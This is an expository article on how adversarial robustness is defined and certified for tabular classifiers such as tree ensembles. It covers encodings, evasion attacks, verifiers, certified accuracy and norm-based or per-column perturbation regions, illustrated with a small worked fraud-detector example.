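# How adversarial robustness is defined and certified for tabular classifiers

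## Tables, classifiers and attacks at prediction time

A tabular classifier is a program that takes one row of a table and returns a class. For example, it might label a card payment as fraudulent or legitimate, or a loan application as accepted or declined. The people behind these rows often want a particular answer, and some of them can change the row's contents. A fraudster can send a smaller payment or use a different device. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. Roughly, a classifier is robust at a row if it classifies the row correctly and no change from a stated set of allowed changes alters the result. Testing a few changes cannot prove robustness, because the set usually contains infinitely many.

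Research on adversarial robustness developed mostly around images, where the allowed changes are those too small for a person to see. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue that imperceptibility is ill-defined for tables and may not matter. They ask whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or swapping an Android phone for an iPhone. Anyone who works with tables therefore has to specify the allowed changes explicitly, for instance as a distance or as a limit on each column. The meaning of such a limit depends on how the table was converted to numbers.

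### Columns and their encoding

A numeric column holds a quantity, such as an amount in dollars, and differences between its values have a meaning. A categorical column holds one of several names with no order among them, such as the type of device. An ordinal column holds values that have an order but no fixed spacing, such as "low", "medium" and "high". How to classify a column is partly a modelling choice. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) treats the loan amount and interest rate in its lending records as numeric and the loan's grade as categorical, although grades run from better to worse. The choice affects an attacker's options, because a move to the neighbouring grade is smaller than a move across the whole scale if grades are ordered, but every change of grade counts the same if they are not. A common way to keep the order, which *TabKDE* (2026) uses, is to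 replace ordinal values with consecutive integers, but this makes all the steps equally long even though the original values have no fixed spacing.

Numeric columns come in very different ranges, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, give this as the reason why models usually need some form of scaling. *Deep Feature Embedding for Tabular Data* (2024) names the two usual forms. Standardisation subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Min-max scaling maps the column onto the interval from 0 to 1:

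scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

If amounts run from $0 to $1,000, a payment of $460 becomes 0.46, and a change of 0.10 is a change of $100. If a single extreme value raised the maximum to $10,000, the same 0.10 would stand for $1,000 throughout the column.

Other preparation steps change the meaning of a distance more. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on 3,030 datasets, cuts off most numeric columns at their 5th and 95th percentiles. It then applies a quantile transform, which replaces each value with its rank among the training rows. A step of 0.10 then means moving past about a tenth of those rows, which might take a change of $5 where many payments have similar amounts and $300 where few do.

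Min-max scaling doesn't change a decision tree's predictions, because the tree's thresholds scale with the values. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) still scales every column to [0, 1], so that an attacker can move each column by the same number ε. For a given ε, the scaling therefore determines how far the attacker can change the original values.

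Categorical columns need a different treatment. One-hot encoding replaces a column with k categories by k indicator columns, exactly one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. With two devices, an emulator becomes (1, 0) and a phone becomes (0, 1). A change of category therefore flips exactly two indicators, as Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, point out, and they reject any altered row in which

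- an indicator holds something other than 0 or 1,
- several indicators of one column are 1, or
- none of them is.

These rules are easy to break by accident. Silva and colleagues ran an attack designed for images on a table of network connections without enforcing the rules, and the attack put numbers as high as 247,739 into the indicators for the connection's state. Some programs instead use label encoding, which numbers the categories 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is compact, but it arbitrarily places category 0 closer to category 1 than to category 2.

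### Trees, ensembles and neural networks

A decision tree sends a row through a series of splits until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a class or a number. Each split compares one column with a threshold and sends the row left if its value is at or below the threshold and right otherwise. The training algorithm builds the tree greedily from the top. It picks the column and threshold that best separate the classes by some score, divides the training rows at that split, and repeats the step on each part. A stump is a decision tree with a single split.

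Single trees tend to be weak or unstable predictors, so most practical models are tree ensembles, which combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree from its own random sample of the training rows, considers only a random selection of columns at each split, and averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote. Gradient boosting grows the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their leaf values. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for gradient boosting. For two classes, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) represents both forests and boosted trees as a sum of the numbers at the leaves the row reaches, one from each tree, and the sign of the sum decides the class.

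A neural network passes the scaled and encoded row through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Its score usually varies continuously with the numeric columns, whereas a tree ensemble's score is a step function that jumps at the thresholds. TabPFN is an unusual neural network because it needs no training on the user's own table. Its developers trained it in advance on millions of synthetic datasets, and the user gives it the labelled rows and the new row together.

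No family is best on most datasets. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang and colleagues compared the best model from each family on the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of them, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. They ran the models at standard settings and used TabPFN's second version; *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026) already includes TabPFN-3 and a rival, TabICLv2. The exact shares will probably change, but a definition of robustness for tables has to work for both step functions and smooth functions.

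### A small fraud detector

Kireev and colleagues reason about a toy fraud detector with two columns, the transaction amount and the device. Add the age of the account as a third column, put a number on every part, and the result is a tree ensemble small enough to check by hand. The amount runs from $0 to $1,000 and the account age from 0 to 1,000 days, both scaled to 0–1. The device is either a phone or an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. The detector's score is the sum of three stumps:

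| Column | Condition | Value if true | Value otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | above 0.40 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Account age | at most 0.50 | +1 | −1 |
| Device | emulator | +1 | −1 |

The detector flags a row as fraud if its score is above 0. The fraudulent row x = (0.46, 0.35, emulator) represents a $460 payment from a 350-day-old account on an emulator. All three conditions hold, so the score is 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 and the detector correctly flags x.

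To clear the row, the fraudster has to bring the score down to 0 or below. A change lowers the score only if it moves a value across a stump's threshold, which switches that stump from its positive to its negative value. Lowering the amount from $1,000 to $401, for example, has no effect because the amount stump gives +1.5 at both.

| Stumps flipped | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5 | fraud |
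| Age | 1.5 − 1 + 1 = 1.5 | fraud |
| Device | 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5 | fraud |
| Amount and age | −1.5 − 1 + 1 = −1.5 | cleared |
| Amount and device | −1.5 + 1 − 1 = −1.5 | cleared |
| Age and device | 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 | cleared |
| All three | −1.5 − 1 − 1 = −3.5 | cleared |

Any two flips are enough to clear the row, but one is not. Each flip lowers the score by twice the stump's value, so flipping the amount lowers it by 3 and flipping any of the others lowers it by 2. The starting score of 3.5 is more than any one of these drops and less than the sum of any two.

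In the original columns, flipping the amount stump requires cutting the payment by at least $60, to $400 or less. Flipping the age stump requires an account older than 500 days, and flipping the device stump requires a real phone.

### Evasion

A fraudster who pays $400 instead of $460 and moves to a phone has carried out an evasion attack, which means changing a row at prediction time so that a trained classifier misclassifies it, without changing the classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes during training by inserting or altering training rows or by tampering with the model's parameters. A fraudster would be poisoning the detector if they got old frauds into the training table labelled "legitimate", so that its next version had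 a higher amount threshold. Robustness against evasion is defined for a classifier that has already been trained, so proving it does not rule out that someone corrupted the training data.

Researchers studied evasion before the work on images that made it famous. Vassilev and colleagues list work by Kearns and Li from 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters from 2004 among the early instances. In 2013, two groups of researchers independently found the first effective method that also worked against neural networks.

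A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its thresholds and leaf values. A black-box attacker can only submit rows and see the output, which may be a score or just the class. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes black-box attacks as the more common situation in practice. An attacker's knowledge can determine whether an attack succeeds, but it doesn't affect a row's robustness, which depends only on whether any of the allowed altered rows would get past the detector.

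### What attacks and certificates establish

A search that finds no attack does not prove that none exists. Suppose someone tests the detector by changing one column of x at a time, trying every possible amount, then every account age, then the other device. This search finds nothing, but it misses the $400 payment from a phone, which differs from x in more than one column and gets past the detector.

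Many real attacks fail on tree models because they follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's score changes fastest. A tree model's score is a step function, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, and the attack has no direction to follow. Chen and colleagues, in their work on robust trees, still found that very small changes to the input were enough to change the class predicted by boosted models of 200 trees, trained on images of digits and clothing. Their attack measures the distance to the nearest change of class and does not need the model's gradient. They note that the lack of a usable gradient might lead people to think trees are safer than neural networks.

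Silva and colleagues trained a CatBoost model to recognise network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical columns, then ran several attacks on 1,000 test rows. An attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model, left accuracy unchanged at 99.3%, probably because the model's output consists of flat steps. A2PM, a method that respects the structure of the table, cut accuracy to 11.3%. Part of this gap may arise because the attacks did not all search the same set of allowed changes. Still, a tester who had run only ZOO would have found no weakness in the model. Averaging over several attacks can also overstate robustness. Silva and colleagues' overall robustness score was 65 out of 100 when they averaged over the attacks suited to tables, and 13 when they counted only the most effective ones.

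Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones. In one study, Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 such defences.

What an attack can and cannot establish becomes exact with one more quantity. The minimal perturbation, r*, is the smallest distance at which some change alters the prediction. Chen and colleagues, in the verification paper, measure distance by the largest change in any single column and define

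r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y₀,

where f is the classifier, δ lists the change to each column, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those changes in absolute value, and y₀ is the correct class of x. An attack that succeeds has found one δ that works, so r* can be no larger than that δ. It gives an upper bound. A lower bound takes a certificate, a proof that the classifier gives every row in a stated region around x the same class as x. If the region contains everything within distance r, then r* is at least r.

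Both bounds are easy to get for the fraud detector if the device is fixed at emulator and only the numeric columns can change. An attacker can reach the row (0.40, 0.51, emulator) by changing the amount by 0.06 and the age by 0.16. That row scores −1.5, so r* ≤ 0.16. If changes are limited to 0.10, the account age stays at or below 0.45, so its stump gives +1, and the emulator gives another +1. Even if the amount stump flips, the score is 0.5 and the row remains flagged. This arithmetic is a certificate that r* ≥ 0.10.

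The true value is 0.15. At exactly that distance the age can reach 0.50, where its stump still gives +1, but any larger distance is enough to flip both numeric stumps. There is therefore no smallest successful change, and r* is the limit that the sizes of successful changes approach (the infimum).

A certificate that stops at 0.10 doesn't show that an attack exists at 0.11, and an attack found at 0.16 doesn't rule out another at 0.155. Certificates and attacks also bound the share of rows in a test set that are truly robust. That share is at least the share that are correctly classified and certified, and at most the share that stay correctly classified under an attack, provided that both figures refer to the same allowed changes.

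## The condition: no allowed change alters the prediction

The certificate for the fraudulent payment x covered every amount and account age within 0.10 of the original, which is infinitely many rows at once. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, give the general form of such a claim. Let the perturbation region P(x) be the set of rows into which an attacker may turn x. It contains x itself, since the attacker can always leave the row alone. A classifier f is stable at x if

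f(z) = f(x) for every z in P(x).

It is robust at x if it is stable at x and f(x) is also the correct class of x.

A counterexample is a row z in P(x) whose predicted class differs from that of x, and one is enough to show that the prediction isn't stable. If the device stays fixed and the numeric columns can change by up to 0.16, then (0.40, 0.51, emulator) is a counterexample for x, so the fraud detector isn't robust at x even though it classifies x correctly.

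Calzavara and colleagues use a trivial classifier to show why stability alone is not enough. A detector that flags every payment is stable at every row and over any region because its prediction never changes, but it also blocks every honest customer. Requiring the correct class partly solves this problem, since the detector is then robust at the fraudulent rows but not at the legitimate ones.

The share of robust rows in a whole table can be misleading when one class dominates. If 99 of every 100 payments are legitimate, a detector that clears everything is robust at 99% of rows and catches no fraud. Real models can come close to this. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, note that tree models from an earlier study were often about as accurate as a constant classifier, because one class dominated the datasets. Reporting robustness separately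 for each class therefore helps.

When a classifier works by adding up a score, "for every" becomes a question about a minimum. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1 and the score as F. For any region, their condition takes the form

G(x, y) = the minimum of y·F(z) over all z in P(x),

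and the classifier is robust at x if G(x, y) is above 0. With fraud as +1, changes of up to 0.10 in the numeric columns give G = 0.5, so the detector is robust at x. Changes of up to 0.16 give G = −1.5. Correctness needs no separate check here, because x belongs to P(x) and a misclassified x already makes the minimum 0 or less.

### A fixed region or the smallest change

One way to assess robustness is to fix a distance ε and check whether any row within ε of x gets a different class. This suits a bank that knows roughly what fraudsters can change. Another way is to find the size of the minimal perturbation, r*, which shows how far each row can change before its class does, without anyone having to choose ε in advance.

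Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on verification that a binary search over ε can find r* by repeatedly checking whether the classifier is stable at a given ε. This works because a classifier that is stable over a region is also stable over any smaller region inside it. As ε grows, the answer can therefore change from "stable" to "unstable" only once, at r*.

For the fraud detector with the device fixed, the certificate at 0.10 and the attack at 0.16 give the starting interval. Each step tests the midpoint:

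| Distance tested | Highest account age within reach | Answer | r* lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.48 | stable | 0.13 and 0.16 |
| 0.145 | 0.495 | stable | 0.145 and 0.16 |
| 0.1525 | 0.5025 | unstable | 0.145 and 0.1525 |

Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers would locate r* to within 0.00006, or about six cents on the amount scale.

The search does not determine whether the detector is stable at exactly r*. At x, r* is 0.15 and the detector is still stable at that distance. If the fraudster had instead used a phone from the start, the row's score would be 1.5, and lowering the amount by exactly 0.06, to 0.40, would flip the amount stump and clear the payment. In that case r* is 0.06 and the detector is unstable at that distance. The two cases differ because a value equal to the threshold goes left, so an attacker lowering a value only has to reach the threshold, while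 one raising it has to exceed it. The condition r* ≥ ε is therefore slightly weaker than stability over all changes up to and including ε.

If f already misclassifies x, r* is 0 because no change is needed. If f assigns x's correct class to every possible row, no change can cause a misclassification, so r* is infinite by convention.

### Stable, counterexample or unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, a row and a region and tries to determine whether the classifier is stable in that region. It can return "stable", a counterexample, or "unknown" if it doesn't reach an answer.

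A sound verifier never returns "stable" for an unstable row. A complete one also returns "stable" for every stable row. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. The two properties bear on the three answers differently:

| Answer | What soundness guarantees | What completeness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The row is stable | Every stable row gets this answer |
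| Counterexample | Nothing, but running the classifier on the counterexample settles the matter | No stable row gets this answer |
| Unknown | Nothing; the row may be stable or unstable | No stable row gets this answer |

A counterexample is quicker to check than a claim of stability, because anyone can confirm that it lies in the region and run the classifier on it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* how the organisers of an annual competition for neural-network verifiers built their rules around this difference. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, but it lost 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers generally didn't know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only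 if the tool supplied a valid counterexample.

This rule can't catch an error that every tool makes. One benchmark's proposers had also removed most of the cases in which an attack succeeded, and they warned that the remaining cases might not expose unsound verifiers. A program that always returned "stable" could do well on them. One entrant, SobolBox, was fairly close to an attack presented as a verifier. It samples the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. That answer is "high-confidence but unsound", according to its own description.

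Complete verification of a tree ensemble is possible because the trees divide all rows into finitely many boxes, each with a constant output. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which concerns ground movement in earthquakes, negates the claim to be proved and passes the negation to a solver. For stability, the negated claim would be "some z in P(x) has a different class from x". Any such row the solver finds is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the classifier is stable.

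The solver always terminates, but it may take too long to be useful. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. A complete verifier with a time limit therefore also returns "unknown" on some rows.

Faster verifiers are incomplete. Andriushchenko and Hein find the lowest value that each tree can contribute within the region and add them up. The true minimum G can't be below this sum, so a positive sum proves that the classifier is robust at x. A sum of 0 or less is inconclusive, because one tree may reach its lowest value only for small payments and another only for large ones, in which case no single payment produces both.

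A verifier can also lose completeness by searching a region larger than P(x), as Ranzato and colleagues describe for one-hot columns. A hypothetical detector adds 1 for each device indicator equal to 1, subtracts 1 for each indicator equal to 0, and then adds a constant of 0.5. An emulator (1, 0) and a phone (0, 1) both score 0.5, so changing the device never clears a payment. But a verifier that treats the two indicators as independent numbers will find (0, 0), which scores −1.5 and represents no device. Ranzato and colleagues prevent such false alarms by building the one-hot rules into the search.

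If a verifier is sound but incomplete, the largest distance at which it returns "stable" is still a lower bound on r*.

### Certified accuracy and what it bounds

Four shares of a test set describe how a classifier copes with a given region:

- Accuracy is the share of rows that the classifier gets right.
- Accuracy under attack is the share for which it gets right both the original row and every altered row that a particular attack tries.
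- True robust accuracy is the share of rows at which it is robust.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a verifier has produced a certificate.

They always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ accuracy.

The proof compares the rows that each share counts. The first inequality holds because a row with a certificate from a sound verifier is stable, and the classifier is robust at any stable row it classifies correctly. The second holds because a classifier that is robust at a row x assigns the correct class to every row in P(x), including the ones the attack tries. The third holds because accuracy under attack counts a row only if the classifier gets the original right.

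This ordering is not guaranteed if the figures refer to different regions. An attack that writes impossible numbers into indicator columns, like the one on the network connections, may change the predictions of a classifier that is robust to all feasible changes. Accuracy under that attack could then be lower than true robust accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Hein measured three of the four shares on a tabular dataset called cod-rna, with changes of up to 0.025 in each column. They computed true robust accuracy with exact methods and certified accuracy with the faster sum over trees. Converted from their error rates, the results are:

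| Model | Accuracy | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted stumps, ordinary training | 95.3% | 57.2% | 55.1% |
| Boosted trees, ordinary training | 96.6% | 62.4% | 52.9% |
| Boosted trees, robust training | 93.1% | 78.7% | 78.6% |

The ordinary trees are robust at more rows than the ordinary stumps but have lower certified accuracy, so certified accuracy alone would rank the two models in the wrong order. The fast method fails to certify the trees at 9.5% of the test rows even though they are robust there, compared with 2.1% for the stumps. Robust training, which minimised an error bound based on the same sum, nearly closed the gap. Low certified accuracy can therefore come from a fragile classifier or from a verifier that doesn't suit it.

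Without an exact method, a model's true robust accuracy can remain quite uncertain. Andriushchenko and Hein quote published results for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 97.33%, and the bounds placed its robust accuracy between 80.68% and 92.05%. For their own boosted trees on the same images, the two bounds met at 87.54%, so that is the exact robust accuracy.

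All four shares describe only the rows in the test set. Calzavara and colleagues propose resilience, which also requires stability at the neighbours of each row. Global robustness requires stability at all possible inputs.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness is the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. In Dwork and colleagues' original version, the outcomes for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people. Ranzato and colleagues use a simpler version, in which everyone similar to x must get the same class as x. This is the formula for stability with P(x) as the set of people similar to x, so they could check fairness with an existing verifier for tree ensembles. The trees they trained for fairness were on average 35–45% fairer than ordinary ones, but their accuracy was on average 3.6% lower.

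Fairness in this sense corresponds to stability rather than robustness, because it doesn't depend on the correct class. A lender that rejects everyone satisfies it. The regions also tend to have different shapes, because similarity based on a distance is symmetric and an attacker's options need not be. For example, a fraudster can wait for an account to get older but can't make it younger.

### Counterfactual explanations

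A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have led to a different decision. *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have counted as a good risk if they had been five years younger and earned $500 more a month. Programs usually find such changes by searching for a row close to the original that gets the desired class. Friedbaum and colleagues observe that most adversarial examples come from solving the same optimisation problem.

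A counterfactual that lies in P(x) is a counterexample to stability, and its distance from x is an upper bound on r*. A bank wants to know that no fraudster can find one, while a rejected loan applicant hopes that a practical one exists. If the lender's classifier is stable at a rejected application x, no change within P(x) would have obtained the loan.

Friedbaum and colleagues also want the change to improve the applicant's real chance of repaying, not just alter the classifier's decision. They train a second model to predict whether the original and altered rows belong to the same class, and they distrust a change if the two models disagree too much. They call this verification, but it tests only one proposed change, not a whole region.

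### Tests with random noise

Many studies call a model robust if its average performance stays high when the data get noisier. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN this way on synthetic tables. In one test they added random columns until there were 512, only two of them informative, and in another they mislabelled up to 35% of the rows. ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other, stayed high, and they conclude that TabPFN is highly robust.

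That is useful to know about a model that has to work with messy data, but it is an average over random disturbances that nobody chose to defeat the model. It doesn't show that the prediction stays the same under every allowed change.

The fraud detector withstands most random noise but not a deliberate attack. Suppose the amount and the account age of x each change by a random number drawn independently and uniformly between −0.16 and 0.16. The detector clears the payment only if the amount falls by at least 0.06, which happens 31% of the time, and the age rises by more than 0.15, which happens 3% of the time. Both happen in about 1% of draws, so the detector still flags the payment 99% of the time. But a fraudster who knows the thresholds can choose these changes and succeed on the first attempt.

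### Fragility certificates

The word "certificate" can also refer to a record of failure. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) studies how a prediction changes when some of the information behind it goes missing or becomes unreliable. The method replaces one group of columns at a time with neutral baseline values, starting with the group whose removal most weakens the prediction. It records each step and the number of removals after which the class changes. Anyone with the same model and settings can recompute the sequence.

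Suppose the baseline for x is a $300 payment made by phone from a 600-day-old account. Replacing x's amount with the baseline amount lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5, and replacing the account age as well lowers it to −1.5, so the prediction fails after two replacements.

Cenacchi and colleagues state that this is "not a formal robustness certificate". It shows one way the prediction can fail, whereas a certificate rules out every failure within its region. The number of removals is not a proven minimum, because the method follows a single path and removing a smaller combination of columns might have changed the class. If the class never changes along that path, another path may still change it.

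Such records can still help people decide which predictions to review. Across seven tabular datasets, a score based on them had a ROC-AUC of 0.915 for identifying confident predictions that changed under other kinds of disturbance. The best score based on the model's confidence or energy reached 0.510, barely better than chance.

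## Regions defined by distance and by limits on each column

The condition that f(z) = f(x) for every z in P(x) requires a definition of P(x). Most work defines P(x) as the set of all rows within distance ε of x. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) similarly uses distance to define evasion as finding the nearest row that gets a different prediction. In a table, "nearest" is ambiguous. A fraudster who pays $60 less from an account that is 160 days older has changed one column measured in dollars and another measured in days, and there are several ways to combine the two changes into one number.

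### Four norms and the attackers they describe

Write δ = z − x for the list of changes, one entry per column, with the numeric columns scaled to 0–1. A norm turns this list into a single size, and the norm ball of radius ε contains every row whose change has a size of at most ε. Four norms are in common use:

| Norm | Size of the change | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of columns that change | Can rewrite a few columns completely and has no access to the rest |
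| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | Has a fixed total to spend, at the same rate in every column |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | Has a shared budget that one large change uses up faster than several small ones with the same total |
| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute change | Can move every column at once, each by up to ε |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 isn't a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.)

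The differences matter once an attacker wants to change more than one column. Suppose ε is 0.10 and the fraudster cuts the payment by $60, a change of 0.06. The account age can still rise by the full 100 days in the ℓ∞ ball, by 80 days in the ℓ2 ball, since √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, and by only 40 days in the ℓ1 ball. Over numeric columns, the ℓ∞ ball is a box, so each column has its own limit, whereas under ℓ1 and ℓ2 a larger change to one column leaves less room to change the others. Under an ℓ0 limit of one column, the fraudster could cut the payment to any amount but then couldn't change the account age.

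Someone who buys an old account replaces the value in one column completely, which fits ℓ0, and someone who can change every entry slightly fits ℓ∞. It is harder to think of a fraudster whose options follow the ℓ2 rule, which appeals partly for mathematical reasons. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) derives guarantees from adding random noise to a row, and Gaussian noise, the most familiar kind, leads to an ℓ2 ball.

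The norm also affects how hard it is to prove robustness. For ensembles of stumps, *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) gives a fast complete method for ℓ0 but shows that complete verification for ℓ1 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The radii of the fraudulent payment

With the device fixed at emulator, clearing the payment x = (0.46, 0.35, emulator) takes a fall of at least 0.06 in the amount and a rise of more than 0.15 in the account age. Making either change larger than necessary never reduces the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size, so the best the fraudster can do is lower the amount by exactly 0.06 and raise the age by as little over 0.15 as possible. As the rise in age approaches 0.15, the sizes approach

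- ℓ∞: max(0.06, 0.15) = 0.15
- ℓ2: √(0.06² + 0.15²) = √0.0261 ≈ 0.162
- ℓ1: 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21.

As with the ℓ∞ value found earlier, no successful change attains any of these three values of r*, because the age has to exceed 0.50. If the bank recorded ages only in whole days, the lowest age that worked would be 501 days and the ℓ∞ value would be 0.151, but a norm ball also contains rows with fractional days.

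Under ℓ0, r* is 2, and the fraudster does attain it, because any attack that changes just these two columns has a distance of 2.

All three numbers measure the distance to the same nearest attack, each in a different norm, so 0.21 being larger than 0.15 doesn't make the detector more robust under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞. A claim such as "robust at ε = 0.16" is incomplete unless it names the norm. At that radius, the ℓ∞ ball contains the successful attack (0.40, 0.51, emulator), while the detector is stable over the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls.

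### How scaling changes the ball

When a column is min-max scaled, the change that ε allows depends on the column's most extreme values. If one outlier increases the range of the amount column from $1,000 to $5,000, ε = 0.05 allows a change of $250 instead of $50.

An outlier that changes the scaling can make a row lose its certificate, even if the row and the model stay the same. If the same payment is made from a phone, cutting the amount to $400 is enough to clear it. With the original scaling and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the amount can fall only to $410 and the age can rise only to 400 days, so the detector is stable. After the outlier, the amount can fall to $210, and the detector is unstable. The threshold is still $400, but r* has fallen from 0.06 to 0.012.

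For the payment from an emulator, the ℓ∞ value stays at 0.15 because the account age determines it, while the ℓ1 value drops from 0.21 to 0.012 + 0.15 = 0.162.

Standardised columns have a similar problem because ε counts standard deviations. If amounts had a standard deviation of $200, ε = 0.05 would allow a change of $10. Readers of a certificate therefore need to know the limits in the original units. It also helps to base the range on something more stable than the largest value in the table, such as the card's spending limit.

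### Separate limits for each column

Even with sensible scaling, one ε for every column assumes that a change of 5% of the range is equally available everywhere. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, decline to measure robustness by the average distance to a misclassification for this reason: it assumes that attackers can change all columns freely and at equal cost. Their training method, GROOT, instead takes a separate entry for each column. Every entry is shorthand for a pair (εl, εr), the furthest the value can go down and up:

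| Entry | Pair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | The column can't change |
| < | (∞, 0) | It can only decrease, by any amount |
| > | (0, ∞) | It can only increase, by any amount |
| <> | (∞, ∞) | It can take any value |
| ε | (ε, ε) | It can move by up to ε either way |
| (εl, εr) | (εl, εr) | It has a different limit in each direction |

The result is always a box. If every column gets the same ε, the box is the ℓ∞ ball.

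Separate limits can give a much more informative certificate for the fraudulent payment. Suppose the amount can take any value, the account can get up to 150 days older but no younger, and the device can't change. The lowest score in this box is −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5, so the detector is robust at x. A bank could conclude that no change to the amount will clear this payment if the fraudster keeps the emulator and waits at most 150 days. The ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 doesn't show this, because it limits changes in the amount to $150 even though the account age is what matters.

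GROOT also lets the user specify which classes attack. Vos and Verwer point out that spammers want spam to pass as ordinary email, but ordinary senders don't want to look like spammers. P(x) then depends on the true class of x, and contains only x itself if that class doesn't attack. For example, an honest $390 payment from a phone and a 480-day-old account scores −1.5, and raising the amount by $11 would get it flagged. For an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, the detector is robust at this row if only fraudsters attack, but not if both classes do.

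Vos and Verwer compared GROOT with ordinary training on 14 datasets, using single trees with a depth of at most 4. They counted a test row as an error if any leaf within reach of the attacker had the wrong class. For a single tree this check is exact, so the results are true robust accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary tree | GROOT |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 34.1% | 92.6% |
| Spam email | 34.0% | 87.4% |
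| Sonar | 4.9% | 43.2% |
| Blood transfusion | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9% | 76.9% |

The tie on the blood transfusion dataset shows that ordinary training isn't always fragile. Vos and Verwer attribute the tie to columns whose values lie more than 0.1 apart.

All these tests used an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1, so they don't show how well GROOT performs with separate limits on decreases and increases, which it supports. The later *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) also allows separate limits but tests only equal ones.

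The later paper does give a way to tell whether a region is too large. If two rows have different correct classes and their regions overlap, no classifier can be robust at both, because a row in the overlap would need two classes. Suppose a legitimate payment sits at (0.40, 0.45, emulator). With ε = 0.05 for everyone, both it and x can turn into (0.43, 0.40, emulator). Vos and Verwer pair off as many conflicting rows as possible without using any row twice. Any classifier fails to be robust on at least one row of each pair, so with m pairs among n rows, robust accuracy can't exceed 1 − m/n. They used this bound to choose ε for their experiments. If only fraudsters attack, the conflict in the example starts at ε = 0.10, when x can reach the legitimate row itself.

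Training against one region doesn't necessarily help against another. Vos and Verwer report in the GROOT paper that when Kantchelian and colleagues hardened tree ensembles against ℓ0 attacks, the ensembles became more robust to those attacks but did worse under other norms.

### Weights and correlations

Separate limits still treat the columns as independent. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual condition ‖δ‖p ≤ ε with

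‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε,

where Ω is a matrix that transforms the changes before the norm measures them. If Ω is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary ball. If Ω is diagonal, each column gets a weight, and a column that changes on its own can move by up to ε divided by its weight. If Ω has entries off the diagonal, the limit on one column depends on what happens to the others.

Erdemir and colleagues build Ω in several ways. Two of them give wider limits to the columns that matter most for the class, measured either by each column's correlation with the label or by its Shapley value, a score for how much the column contributes to the model's output. In a third, experts specify which columns an attacker can alter. Freezing a column in the formula would require an infinitely large weight, because a weight of zero would remove the column's limit. In practice, the training program leaves frozen columns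 unchanged.

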